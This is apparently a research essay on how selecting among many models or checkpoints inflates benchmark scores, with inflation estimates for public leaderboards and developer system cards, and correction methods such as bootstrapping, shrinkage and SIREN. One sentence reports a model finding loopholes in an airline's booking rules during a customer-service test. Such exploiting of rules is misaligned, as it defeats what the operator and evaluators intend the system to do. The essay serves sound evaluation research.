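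*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason why reuse did so little harm. Among 66 ImageNet models, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Similar models' scores on the same test set tend to be off by similar amounts, so testing another one adds little chance of a large error. By the standard calculation, a test set of 50,000 images is enough to measure about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, all to within 1 point with 95% confidence. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

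### Benchmarks with 30 to 500 questions

The benchmarks in these image studies have thousands of questions. The table applies the same reasoning to smaller benchmarks, assuming models that are 75.6% accurate (the ImageNet average) and agree on 85% of questions. The third column gives the margin of error that would hold for all 100 scores at once with 95% confidence, using the standard calculation for models fixed in advance. The last column gives one standard error of the paired difference, which is the margin used in the version of the Ladder that Blum and Hardt tested.

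| Questions | Standard error of one score (points) | Margin for 100 models (points) | Smallest gain the Ladder would publish (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| 89 | 4.6 | 16 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 7.8 | 27 | 7.1 |

Whatever the number of questions, 85% agreement between models reduces the noise in a comparison by a little over a third, compared with independent mistakes. But going from 50,000 questions to 500 makes the noise ten times as large. The Ladder is also less reassuring for small benchmarks, because its result applies only to developers who ignore unclear gains. On a single pass through a 30-question test, they would have to ignore most improvements of less than about 7 points.

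The reassurance therefore applies to small benchmarks mainly when they rank models that are far apart. It doesn't apply to the scores themselves, or to choices between close candidates. Hu and Tang's results are the most direct evidence at this size. With 64 questions, their final scores were 5 to 12 points too high. With 500 questions, the inflation would probably be a few points at most, but that can still exceed the real difference between two good candidates.

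Language model developers also tend to follow many scores at once, which further weakens the Ladder's protection. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that with several criteria, many more submissions can count as the best in some respect, and each of these reveals something about the questions. In the worst case, the number of questions needed for reliable scores grows only as ln K when the number of criteria is fixed, but as √K once the number of criteria is proportional to ln K.

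Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the problem on four language model benchmarks with an attack similar to Blum and Hardt's. They submitted thousands of random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, then combined the successful rules by majority vote. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, the combined system came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials. This rose to 95% when the attacker saw the task scores of each submission, unless an earlier one had matched or beaten it on every task. The attack was deliberate and used up to 32,768 submissions. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has the same problem.

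## How large the inflation is on frontier evaluation suites

Xu and colleagues estimated that luck raised the top score on 14 public leaderboards by 0.09 to 3.86 points. Those leaderboards rank systems submitted by rival teams. When a developer chooses among its own checkpoints, the inflation has to be calculated from the numbers of questions and runs that developers report.

### Fourteen public leaderboards

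The estimates come from repeatedly redrawing each benchmark's tasks, ranking the models again and measuring how much the draw raised the new winner's score. The inflation averaged 1.3 points and exceeded 1 point on seven of the 14 leaderboards. The last column of the table counts the leading models whose order can't be determined from the tasks.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Correction (points) | Models in leading group |
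|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 2.20 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 0.18 | 1 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 0.12 | 1 |
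| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 0.09 | 2 |

The two largest corrections are for benchmarks with 50 tasks, but the number of tasks isn't the only factor. The Retail and Telecom sections of Tau2, which tests customer-service agents, each have 114 tasks and the same number of models, yet the Retail correction is 12 times as large as the Telecom one. In Telecom, one model scores close to 100% and is clearly ahead. It came first in 94% of the redraws, so luck had little influence on which model ranked first. WildBench has the most tasks of the 14 benchmarks, and its graded scores vary less than pass/fail scores do.

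These corrections are probably too small. Their size depends on how many tasks each redraw contains, and the setting that Xu and colleagues fixed in advance gave the smallest correction on every leaderboard. Other settings gave corrections of up to 1.9 points for SWE-bench Verified and 6.1 for Tau2 Airline, but they overcorrect when the leader is far ahead.

A more direct measurement also gives larger values. The researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, found the leader on one half and scored it on the other, repeating this 200 times. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the leader scored 2.4 points higher on the half used to select it than on the other half. Inflation is about √2 times as large on half a benchmark as on a whole one, so this suggests 1.7 points for the full benchmarks, compared with the average correction of 1.3.

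For SWE-bench Verified, the same calculation gives an inflation of 1.4 points. In simulated leaderboards modelled on it, where the true abilities were known, the winner's score was also 1.4 points too high. An estimate of 0.9 to 1.4 points is therefore fair for that leaderboard.

The audit used leaderboards as they stood between August 2024 and April 2026. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had reached 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, according to a table compiled by R&D World (2026). The noise at that score is about half as large as at 79.2%, so the inflation among equally close rivals would also be about half as large.

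### Records that rise by four tasks

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks out of 500, and seven of the 13 rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points.

Those seven records may still reflect real improvements. The previous record was also the highest of many scores, so it was inflated too, and some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. But a lead of four tasks is weak evidence that the new system is better. In the February 2026 snapshot, the two joint leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third-placed system came first in 26.4%.

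The year's total progress is much more certain than any single step. The median step was 0.8 points, so at least seven steps were at least that large, and each of the others was at least one task, or 0.2 points. The total rise was therefore at least 6.8 points. If all 173 entries had been equally good, with noise following Wang's rule, the best score would have been about 3.5 points too high. Most entries were too far below the leaders to set a record, so luck explains much less than half of the rise.

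### What the audit leaves out

The audit covers one entry per system and has no record of the attempts behind each entry. If a team ran its agent five times and submitted the best result, or chose the best of 20 checkpoints before submitting, the correction doesn't remove that luck from the entry's score. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting and repeated submissions among the biases their estimates exclude.

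With one answer per task, redrawing the tasks picks up noise from the models' answers as well as from the choice of questions. The paper describes the audit more narrowly, as conditional on the answers already given, which would mean it doesn't measure how scores would change if the models answered again. The audit can't detect a fault that affected a whole run, such as an overloaded server.

None of the corrections applies directly to checkpoints. Checkpoints from one training run share more of their question noise than rival systems do, which lowers the inflation, but they usually differ less in ability, which raises it.

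### What developers report

The fullest account of testing practice is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. The two models share weights, but Fable has additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November. The standard procedure in the *System Card* was to average scores over five runs. The table shows scores on nine of the benchmarks, all for Fable 5.1 except the ArXivMath score, which is for Mythos 5.1.

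| Benchmark | What it tests | Questions | Runs averaged | Score | Error stated with the score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert knowledge | 2,500 | 5 | 60.9% | none |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal documents | 1,235 | 5 | 19.1% | ±0.92 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Programming | 300 | 5 | 89.1% | none |
| DeepSWE | Long programming tasks | 113 | 5 | 67.4% | none |
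| OSWorld 2.0, strict marking | Operating a computer | 108 | 5 | 41.7% | none |
| Toolathlon Verified | Office and web tools | 108 | 3 | 77.8% | none |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific computing | 70 | 10 | 52.6% | ±3.5 to 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line work | 66 | 15 | 55.8% | ±1.6 to 2 |
| ArXivMath, no tools | Research mathematics | 49 | 4 | 91.3% | none |

The stated standard errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science are hard to compare. Anthropic attributes the larger error on Terminal-Bench-Science to tasks that a model solves either nearly always or nearly never, but the method of calculation may matter more. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the binomial formula gives 1.6 to 1.9 points if all 660 or 990 attempts are treated as independent, which Miller warned against. If tasks vary in difficulty as Wang assumed, the full standard error is about 4.4 points on Terminal-Bench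 4.0 and 3.8 to 4.4 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, so the two tests are probably about equally precise.

Anthropic says it takes "snapshots" of a model during training and that, unless otherwise stated, the scores it reports are from the final one. It doesn't say how it chose the final snapshot or whether benchmark scores influenced the choice.

An earlier card shows that Anthropic tests several checkpoints on the same benchmark. In a customer-service test, the model found loopholes in an airline's booking rules, and this behaviour "persisted across multiple evaluation checkpoints", according to the card as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.5*. The quoted passage does not indicate that the scores decided which checkpoint Anthropic released.

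A revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) identifies which alignment tests the company built after training. Those tests can't have influenced choices made during training, although a developer could still use such tests to choose among finished candidates.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the company averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3 Deep Think reports a score on the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad averaged over eight runs on nine problems. Averaging doesn't remove the luck of which nine problems were on the test. The same document reports a physics benchmark as pass@8, which counts a question as solved if any of eight answers is right. Pass@8 measures a different quantity from pass@1, so the difference between them isn't inflation and the two scores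 aren't comparable.

### Estimated inflation for one developer's checkpoints

The inflation among equally good candidates is e × g(K), so an estimate needs a value of e for each benchmark. Wang's rule for similar models gives the noise of a single run. Averaging r runs reduces only the answer noise, which was at least 97% of the variance in Wang's two related training runs. Taking that share gives

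e (one run) = √( p(1 − p) / 2n )

e (r runs) = e (one run) × √( 0.97/r + 0.03 )

Results from Terminal-Bench-Science can be used to test the assumption behind Wang's rule on newer agent tasks. Anthropic found that a given model's success rate was either at least 80% or at most 20% on two-thirds of the benchmark's tasks. Wang's assumption predicts a share of 59% for a model that scores 50% overall, and 70% for one that scores 25%. The models tested scored between 25% and 53%, so the assumption fits the results well.

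Developers don't usually publish how many candidates they chose from, so the table uses 5, 20 and 100. The low and high cases both assume that the candidates are equally good, that the developer chooses using this benchmark alone, and that it publishes the same scores it used to choose. In the low case, the developer averages as many runs per candidate as Anthropic does for its published scores. In the high case, it runs each candidate once.

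| Benchmark | Noise of one run, e (points) | Inflation, 5 candidates (low to high) | 20 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 1.3 | 0.7 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.4 | 1.5 to 3.2 |
| DeepSWE | 3.1 | 1.7 to 3.6 | 2.8 to 5.8 | 3.7 to 7.8 |
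| OSWorld 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.8 to 3.9 | 3.0 to 6.3 | 4.0 to 8.4 |
| Toolathlon Verified | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.3 | 3.1 to 5.3 | 4.2 to 7.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 4.2 | 1.7 to 4.9 | 2.8 to 7.9 | 3.8 to 10.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 to 5.0 | 2.5 to 8.1 | 3.3 to 10.8 |
| ArXivMath | 2.8 | 1.7 to 3.3 | 2.8 to 5.3 | 3.7 to 7.1 |

The high case applies to a developer or leaderboard entrant that tests each candidate once and publishes the winning run. It doesn't estimate the inflation in Anthropic's scores, because Anthropic publishes averages. For ArXivMath, the high values are somewhat too large, because a model with a true ability of 91% can score at most 9 points too high.

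Two checks suggest that even the low values are closer to upper bounds than to best estimates. The first uses Anthropic's results on Toolathlon, which include the share of tasks solved in all three runs and the share solved in at least one. Fable 5.1 solved only nine of the 108 tasks in some runs but not others, which implies answer noise of 1.6 points per run. The same calculation gives 2.0 to 2.4 points for four other Claude models. Wang's rule gives 2.7 to 3.0 points for the five models, so it overstates the noise on this benchmark, most of all for the newest model.

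The second check is the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The formula for equally good candidates gives 2.1 points of inflation for the 13 systems in the leading group, compared with the 0.9 to 1.4 points measured there. Those systems aren't equally good, and checkpoints won't be either. If the true abilities of 20 checkpoints had a standard deviation of 2 points, the low estimate for Terminal-Bench 4.0 would fall from 2.5 points to 1.4, and the high estimate only from 8.1 to 7.3.

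The inflation depends heavily on whether the published score comes from the same runs that selected the winner. Suppose a developer runs 20 checkpoints once each on Terminal-Bench 4.0, picks the best and publishes its average over 15 new runs. The only inflation left comes from the winner's luck with the 66 tasks. If the tasks account for 3% of the noise variance, the inflation falls from 8.1 points to 0.2. If the candidates come from different recipes and the tasks account for 20%, it falls to 1.6. If the developer instead runs every checkpoint 15 times and publishes the winner's average from those same runs, the inflation is 2.5 points with the 3% share. Both procedures produce a published average of 15 runs, so a reader can't estimate the inflation without knowing which one the developer used.

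### Averaged runs, many evaluations and large gains

Frontier developers could argue that inflation in their scores is small because they average several runs, consider many evaluations when choosing a model, and make gains much larger than the noise. There is good evidence for each of these reasons.

Choosing by many evaluations at once does reduce the inflation, though not evenly. If a developer picks the candidate with the highest plain average over B benchmarks and the errors are independent, the inflation on benchmark b is

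inflation on b = g(K) × e_b² / √( e₁² + e₂² + ... + e_B² )

Choosing the highest scorer among 20 equally good candidates inflates the winner's average score across the nine benchmarks above by 0.8 points, given the published numbers of runs. The inflation is only 0.05 points on Humanity's Last Exam, but 0.9 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 1.4 on Toolathlon. Scores on the noisiest benchmarks are inflated most because those benchmarks have the most influence on which candidate wins. With a single run of each benchmark, the inflation on Terminal-Bench 4.0 would be 4.0 points.

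The scores in the Anthropic card don't look like those of a model chosen to win every comparison. Fable 5.1 scored lower than the older Claude Opus 5 on SWE-bench Multimodal (54.7% against 59.4%) and on Toolathlon (77.8% against 80.6%). It also scored slightly lower than Fable 5 on FrontierCode, a test of whether code changes are ready to merge.

Some gains are too large for selection to explain. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the score rose 27.9 points, from 24.7% with Fable 5 to 52.6% with Fable 5.1. The largest inflation in the table for that benchmark is 10.6 points, which requires 100 equally good candidates with one run each. On SWE-bench Pro, the June scores in the R&D World table span 21.7 points, from 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 80.3% for Mythos 5.

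Results on private questions are stronger evidence, because a developer can't choose a checkpoint using questions it doesn't have. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, ranks models on a private set, where Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%, Opus 5 26.9% and Fable 5 17.1%. The Legal Agent Benchmark has both public and private problems. Fable 5.1 passed 19.1% of the 1,235 public ones in Anthropic's tests and 16.7% of the 120 private ones in tests by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. The 2.4-point drop could reflect a small inflation, but the private score has a standard error of 3.4 points, and the two tests used different software and reasoning settings. Fable 5.1 met a larger share of individual marking criteria on the private problems (93.3%) than on the public ones (90.8%).

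Outside reruns on the same tasks can test whether luck in the model's answers inflated a score. Anthropic compares its own scores for Opus 5 and Fable 5 with those on the public leaderboards of Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Its scores were 0.5 and 3.3 points higher in two of the four comparisons and 2.5 and 1.0 points lower in the other two, which averages to 0.1 points higher. Four comparisons are too few to rule out an inflation of 1 or 2 points, and they can't detect luck with the tasks, which would affect both sets of scores equally.

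### Small tests, near-ties and expensive agents

The reply is weakest where score differences are small, as many are at the frontier. In the R&D World table, Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview scored 85.0% and 85.4% on OSWorld-Verified, 88.0% and 87.9% on the web-search test BrowseComp, and 64.5% and 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. In the September card, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are 0.4 points apart on SWE-bench Multilingual. Even with five candidates, inflation on this benchmark is more than 0.4 points in the table's low case.

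The science test GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. *Section 6*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, puts the leading models between 91.3% and 94.5%, a gap of about six questions. Choosing the best of 20 equally good checkpoints based on one run each would inflate the winner's score by about 2.4 points, or three-quarters of that gap.

If two rival developers each publish the best of 20 checkpoints, selection inflates their scores by similar amounts and the comparison remains roughly fair. The comparison is less fair when selection inflates only one score. Anthropic retested Opus 5 on the August 2026 version of OSWorld 2.0, so lucky answers from earlier tests no longer counted. The new model, Fable 5.1, led by 2.1 points under strict marking, which is only about one standard error even without selection. If Anthropic had used these same runs to choose Fable 5.1 from five equally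 good checkpoints, selection alone would have added 1.8 points. Nothing in the card indicates that it did so, but the lead is too small to rule it out.

Averaging repeated runs is most expensive on agent benchmarks, which also tend to have few tasks. FrontierSWE has 34 tasks, and the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on each. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports that the model costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' own tests. At that price, one run of a 66-task benchmark would cost about $1,750, and running 20 checkpoints 15 times each would cost about $525,000. A developer pays less than the list price but still has good reason to run most checkpoints once and save the repeated runs for the model it releases.

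Developers know how to raise benchmark scores. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, says this is expensive, but that the way to do it is much clearer than the way to create meaningful benchmarks. A single agent run can mislead developers. In the trials of Mythos Preview that *Section 6* summarises, SWE-bench Multimodal scores ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%, so a team that ran each checkpoint once could see a 5-point improvement between two equally good ones.

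Even an inflation of several points may not be the main reason a published score differs from what users get. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although the two have identical weights. After Anthropic re-released Fable 5 with added safeguards, Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reported that its score on 480 professional tasks hardly changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. Its score on a set of debugging tasks fell from 69.7% to 50.3%.

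## Ways to correct or avoid the inflation

A team can correct an inflated score by measuring the winner again, or by estimating how much of the score came from luck and subtracting it. Neither method changes which checkpoint won. To choose better, the team has to reduce the noise before choosing, which also lowers the inflation.

### Scoring the winner again

The simplest repair is to pick the winner, discard the scores that picked it, and test it again. If the model gives new answers to the same questions, the luck in the old answers disappears, but the winner keeps any advantage from questions that happened to suit it. With independent, normally distributed noise, selection favours each source of noise in proportion to its variance, so

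remaining inflation = original inflation × (question noise variance / e²)

In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 example, where the questions accounted for 3% of the variance, rerunning the selected checkpoint cut the inflation from 8.1 points to 0.2. The team has to leave out the selection run completely. If it averages that run with four new ones, a fifth of the inflation from randomness in the model's answers remains.

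A separate reporting set removes both kinds of luck, but it leaves fewer questions for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose 20 checkpoints have true abilities near 50% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the team has 500 questions. If the team uses all 500 to choose, Wang's rule gives an e of 1.6 points. The winner is on average 1.0 points better than the pool average, and its score is on average 2.5 points too high. If the team chooses on 250 questions and reports on the other 250, the winner is on average 0.8 points better than the pool average. Its reported score is right on average, but the standard error rises from 2.2 to 3.2 points.

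The reporting set avoids the inflation only as long as it doesn't influence the choice of checkpoint. A team that dislikes the result and tries the second-best checkpoint on the same questions has started using those questions to choose a checkpoint.

Hu and Tang tested a small reporting set in their loops with 16 selection questions. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop nominally uses on candidates. The reported gain was no longer too high on average, and its root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical error size, fell from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

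An error of 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain. If q is the share of questions that exactly one of the two versions gets right and Δ the true difference in accuracy, then the paired formula becomes

standard error of the gain = √( (q − Δ²) / n )

With q = 0.2, a small Δ and 64 questions, this is 5.6 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 500 questions.

### Shrinking the lead

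Shrinkage, which multiplies the winner's lead by the reliability, needs no further testing. Estimating the reliability from the candidates' own scores makes this an empirical Bayes method. The steps are:

1. Calculate the average and the variance of the candidates' scores.
2. Estimate e² by comparing the candidates question by question.
3. Subtract e² from the variance of the scores to get s², or use zero if the result is negative.
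4. Calculate the corrected score as average + s²/(s² + e²) × (score − average).

Suppose 20 checkpoints average 50%, their scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the winner scores 55%. If the standard error of each score is e = 1.6 points, the estimated variance of the checkpoints' true scores is s² = 6.25 − 2.56 = 3.69. The reliability is then 3.69 / 6.25 = 0.59, so the winner's corrected score is 50 + 0.59 × 5, or about 53.0%.

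The corrected score depends heavily on the estimated spread, and twenty scores determine a standard deviation only to within about 16%. If the long-run standard deviation were 2.1 points instead of 2.5, the corrected score would be 52.1%, and if it were 2.9, the score would be 53.5%. An error in e matters as much. With e = 2.0, the corrected score would be 51.8%.

The choice of which checkpoints to pool also matters, since a few very bad ones can make a lucky lead look real. Xu and colleagues tested a form of shrinkage on simulated 173-entry leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified. It removed only 0.3 of the 1.4 points of inflation, probably because it fitted one distribution to the whole leaderboard. Most of the variance across all entries is real, but the leaders are close together. A team choosing among checkpoints could avoid this problem by calculating the average and spread only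 from late checkpoints, starting at a step fixed in advance.

Shrinkage also misses errors that all the candidates share. Hu and Tang's tests with 16 questions overstated the best rewrite's advantage over its round's average by 5.0 points. Shrinking that advantage by a reliability estimated from the loop's own records brought the average estimate to within 0.6 points of the truth. When they applied the same correction to the total gains of 151 complete runs, the overall average was nearly right, but the averages for particular models and tasks were off by as much as 8.5 points in one direction and 5.8 in the other. Every rewrite in a round is compared with the same current version, so luck in that version's score shifts all the measured gains together.

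### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by repeating the selection on random samples of the benchmark's own questions. (N in the method's name is the number of questions, written n here.) Their method needs every candidate's mark on every question, including the losers' marks:

1. Draw m questions at random, allowing repeats, and keep all the candidates' marks on each one. Xu and colleagues use m = n^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500.
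2. Find the candidate with the highest score on this sample.
3. Subtract that candidate's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample.
4. Repeat 5,000 times, average the differences and multiply by √(m/n).

The result is the amount to subtract from the top score. The last multiplication is needed because a sample of m questions is noisier than the full benchmark. Keeping all candidates' marks on each question together preserves the correlation between candidates, so there is no need to estimate it.

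The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many questions each time as the benchmark contains, underestimates the inflation when two models are equally good. Such models usually get different scores by luck, and the bootstrap resamples as if this gap were real, so the leader wins too many of the repeated selections. Drawing fewer questions adds enough noise to outweigh the gap, which makes the winner of each selection almost random.

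For two equally good models with independent errors, the size of the effect is easy to derive. If D is the gap between their scores and τ the standard deviation of the noise that resampling adds to it, the winner of a sample scores on average τ × φ(D/τ) too high. Averaging over the possible values of D and rescaling gives

share of the inflation removed = 1 / √(1 + m/n)

The ordinary bootstrap should remove 71% of the inflation, compared with 81% for samples of 268 questions out of 500 and 96% for samples of 41. Results were similar in the simulation of two models half a point apart, where samples of 268 removed 82% and samples of 41 removed 96%.

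Small samples cause the opposite error, overcorrection, when one candidate is clearly ahead, because they hide its real lead. With a 10-point gap between the two models, the true inflation is less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracts 0.18 points with samples of 268 and 0.82 with samples of 41.

The best sample size therefore depends on how close the candidates are. In simulations with 100 equally good models, m = n^0.9 gave typical errors about 50% larger than the best setting, which was between n^0.4 and n^0.6. When true abilities spanned two standard errors, every exponent from 0.4 to 0.9 came within 8% of the best, and when they spanned 15, exponents of 0.7 or more did best. A team can estimate the spacing by dividing the range of observed scores by the standard error of one score, though noise alone spreads the scores of ten equally good models over about three standard errors.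 Late checkpoints from one run are often nearly equal in ability, so the best sample size for them is smaller than for the models on a public leaderboard.

When Xu and colleagues split the tasks of each of the 14 leaderboards into halves, the correction reduced the average size of the gap between the leader's two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, it reduced the gap from 1.96 points to 0.18. It removed too little on the 50 instruction-following tasks of LiveBench, where 3.2 of the 7.8 points remained. On Tau2 Airline, which also has 50 tasks, it overcorrected, changing a gap of 4.4 points into a gap of 1.6 in the opposite direction.

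They also compared four corrections on 100 simulated leaderboards. One of them, repeated half-splits, averages the same gap between halves over 200 random splits. It then multiplies the average by √(1/2) to allow for the smaller question sets and subtracts the result from the winner's score on all the questions.

| Correction | Average error of the top score (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
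|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Shrinkage (empirical Bayes) | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated half-splits | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Repeated half-splits leave the least bias, but the size of their correction varies more from one leaderboard to another, so their typical error is slightly larger than with the m-out-of-N bootstrap. No method gets the typical error below 1.5 points. A correction subtracts the average luck in a winning score and doesn't adjust for whether a particular winner was luckier than usual.

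The method assumes that the questions are independent. On Tau2 Telecom, resampling whole groups of related tasks raised the correction from 0.18 points to 1.05, but this estimate is very rough because there were only three groups. On SWE-bench Verified, allowing for tasks from the same software project hardly changed the correction. If a team has already used the questions in earlier rounds of development, the method doesn't remove the luck carried over from those rounds.

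The same samples also show how stable each model's rank is. The leading group on SWE-bench Verified has 13 models when each model's range of ranks must contain at least 80% of its results, and 24 when the range must contain at least 95%. A team whose checkpoints fall into one such group risks little by choosing the one that is cheapest to run.

### SIREN

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a method called SIREN for scores that come out of an automatic search for prompts or programs. It starts when the search has finished:

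1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates, and take a pool of questions that the search didn't use.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves, and score every candidate on the first.
3. Turn these scores into weights that add up to 1, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the second half, using the weights.
5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

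The weights come from the softmax function. If S_k is candidate k's score on the first half, written as a proportion, then

weight of candidate k = exp(S_k/τ) / sum over all j of exp(S_j/τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader, and is unrelated to the τ in the bootstrap calculation. The confidence interval comes from a multiplier bootstrap, which draws a random weight for every question 2,000 times. It accounts for each question's effect on both the weights that favour the leader and the scores on the second half.

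SIREN weights the candidates instead of picking a single winner because the winner can change abruptly when two candidates are close, and the bootstrap misses this variation. In a simulation with two candidates, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time contained it as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with softmax weights.

The researchers tested SIREN on the maths and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 11 open models, two search programs and four search budgets, for a total of 176 cases. Across the four combinations of subject and search program, the highest score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

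This comparison is weak evidence about the winner's curse, because its reference value is the quantity SIREN is designed to estimate. The experiments used τ = 1, which makes the weights almost equal. With two candidates scoring 60% and 50%, the first gets a weight of 52.5% and the second 47.5%. SIREN therefore estimates something close to the shortlist's average score, rather than the score of the one candidate a team would release.

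With the smallest search budget on maths, the best prompt for the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.4%, while SIREN gave 21.3%. Almost none of this 11-point gap was inflation, because when the researchers repeatedly picked the best prompt on one part of the questions and scored it on the rest, the average was 32.3%.

The researchers also compared each method's estimate with how its own selection rule performed on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about whether the search had beaten the default prompt in 165 of the 176 cases. A team that releases only its best checkpoint can still use the repeated splits, but it should pick a single winner in each split or set τ far lower. With τ = 0.01, a lead of 1 point multiplies a candidate's weight by 2.7. The interval then becomes less reliable when candidates are close.

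### Confidence intervals for a winner

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, calculate 95% intervals that take the selection into account. With independent normal errors, the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's, so the rest of its bell curve is impossible. If the winner scored x, the runner-up scored L and the winner's true ability is μ, then

P(score ≥ x, given that it won) = Φ((μ − x)/e) / Φ((μ − L)/e)

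The interval contains every μ for which this probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The μ that makes it exactly 50% is an estimate that is too high as often as it is too low. For a winning score of 60% and e = 2 points, the results depend on the lead over the runner-up:

| Lead (points) | Estimate | 95% interval allowing for selection |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60.0% | 55.9% to 63.9% |
| 2 | 59.4% | 52.1% to 63.9% |
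| 0.2 | 46.3% | below 0% to 62.1% |

The usual interval is 56.1% to 63.9% in every row. When the lead is large, allowing for selection hardly changes the interval. When the lead is only 0.2 points, the method is useless, because a much weaker candidate, if it won, would most likely also have won by a narrow margin.

A cruder interval avoids this problem by covering all the candidates at once, so it holds whichever one wins. For 20 candidates with independent errors, it extends 3.0 standard errors in each direction, which in this example is from 54.0% to 66.0%. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey also propose a hybrid that uses this kind of interval to limit the conditional one when the leaders are nearly tied. Xu and colleagues point out that conditional methods need a separate derivation for every selection rule. A team that picks a checkpoint by weighing several benchmarks and its own impressions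 therefore has no formula to apply.

### Spending the evaluation budget better

None of these corrections helps find a better checkpoint. The most direct way to find one is to sample more answers per question, as long as answer noise is larger than question noise. In the earlier example of 20 checkpoints with s = 2 and e = 6, going from one answer per question to four raised the winner's real lead from 1.2 points to 2.1.

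The team can do better with the same number of runs by concentrating them on the finalists. Suppose it runs each of the 20 checkpoints twice, then runs the five highest scorers eight more times each. This takes 80 runs, the same as running every checkpoint four times. Counting answer noise only, the finalist with the highest average over its ten runs is about 2.5 points better than the pool, compared with 2.1 for the winner when every checkpoint gets four runs. Its score is about 2.2 points too high, compared with 4.7. This works because the first round only has to keep the best candidates, which takes less precision than picking one.

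Several automatic search programs already test candidates in stages. Hu and Tang mention that GEPA tries each new prompt on a small batch of questions before a full test, and that two systems for improving agents test candidates on increasingly large sets of tasks. Others treat the choice as a bandit problem, which means dividing trials among options while learning which is best. A staged evaluation still uses its own results to pick the winner, so the reported score should come from new answers, and from new questions if possible.

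Adding questions to the benchmark reduces the inflation when the candidates differ in which questions they get right, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many questions. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that reducing the average inflation to 1 point would take 631 tasks, reducing it to half a point would take 2,522, and reducing it to a quarter of a point would take 10,086.

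A larger question set can also improve the choice of prompt, although it didn't for GEPA. Hu and Tang tested this with MIPROv2, a program that proposes a set of prompts and then searches among them. On TREC, the real improvement over the starting prompt was 11.4 points when MIPROv2 used 256 questions, but only 5.8 points with 16. On Banking77, the prompt it chose with 16 questions was 1.6 points worse than the starting one.

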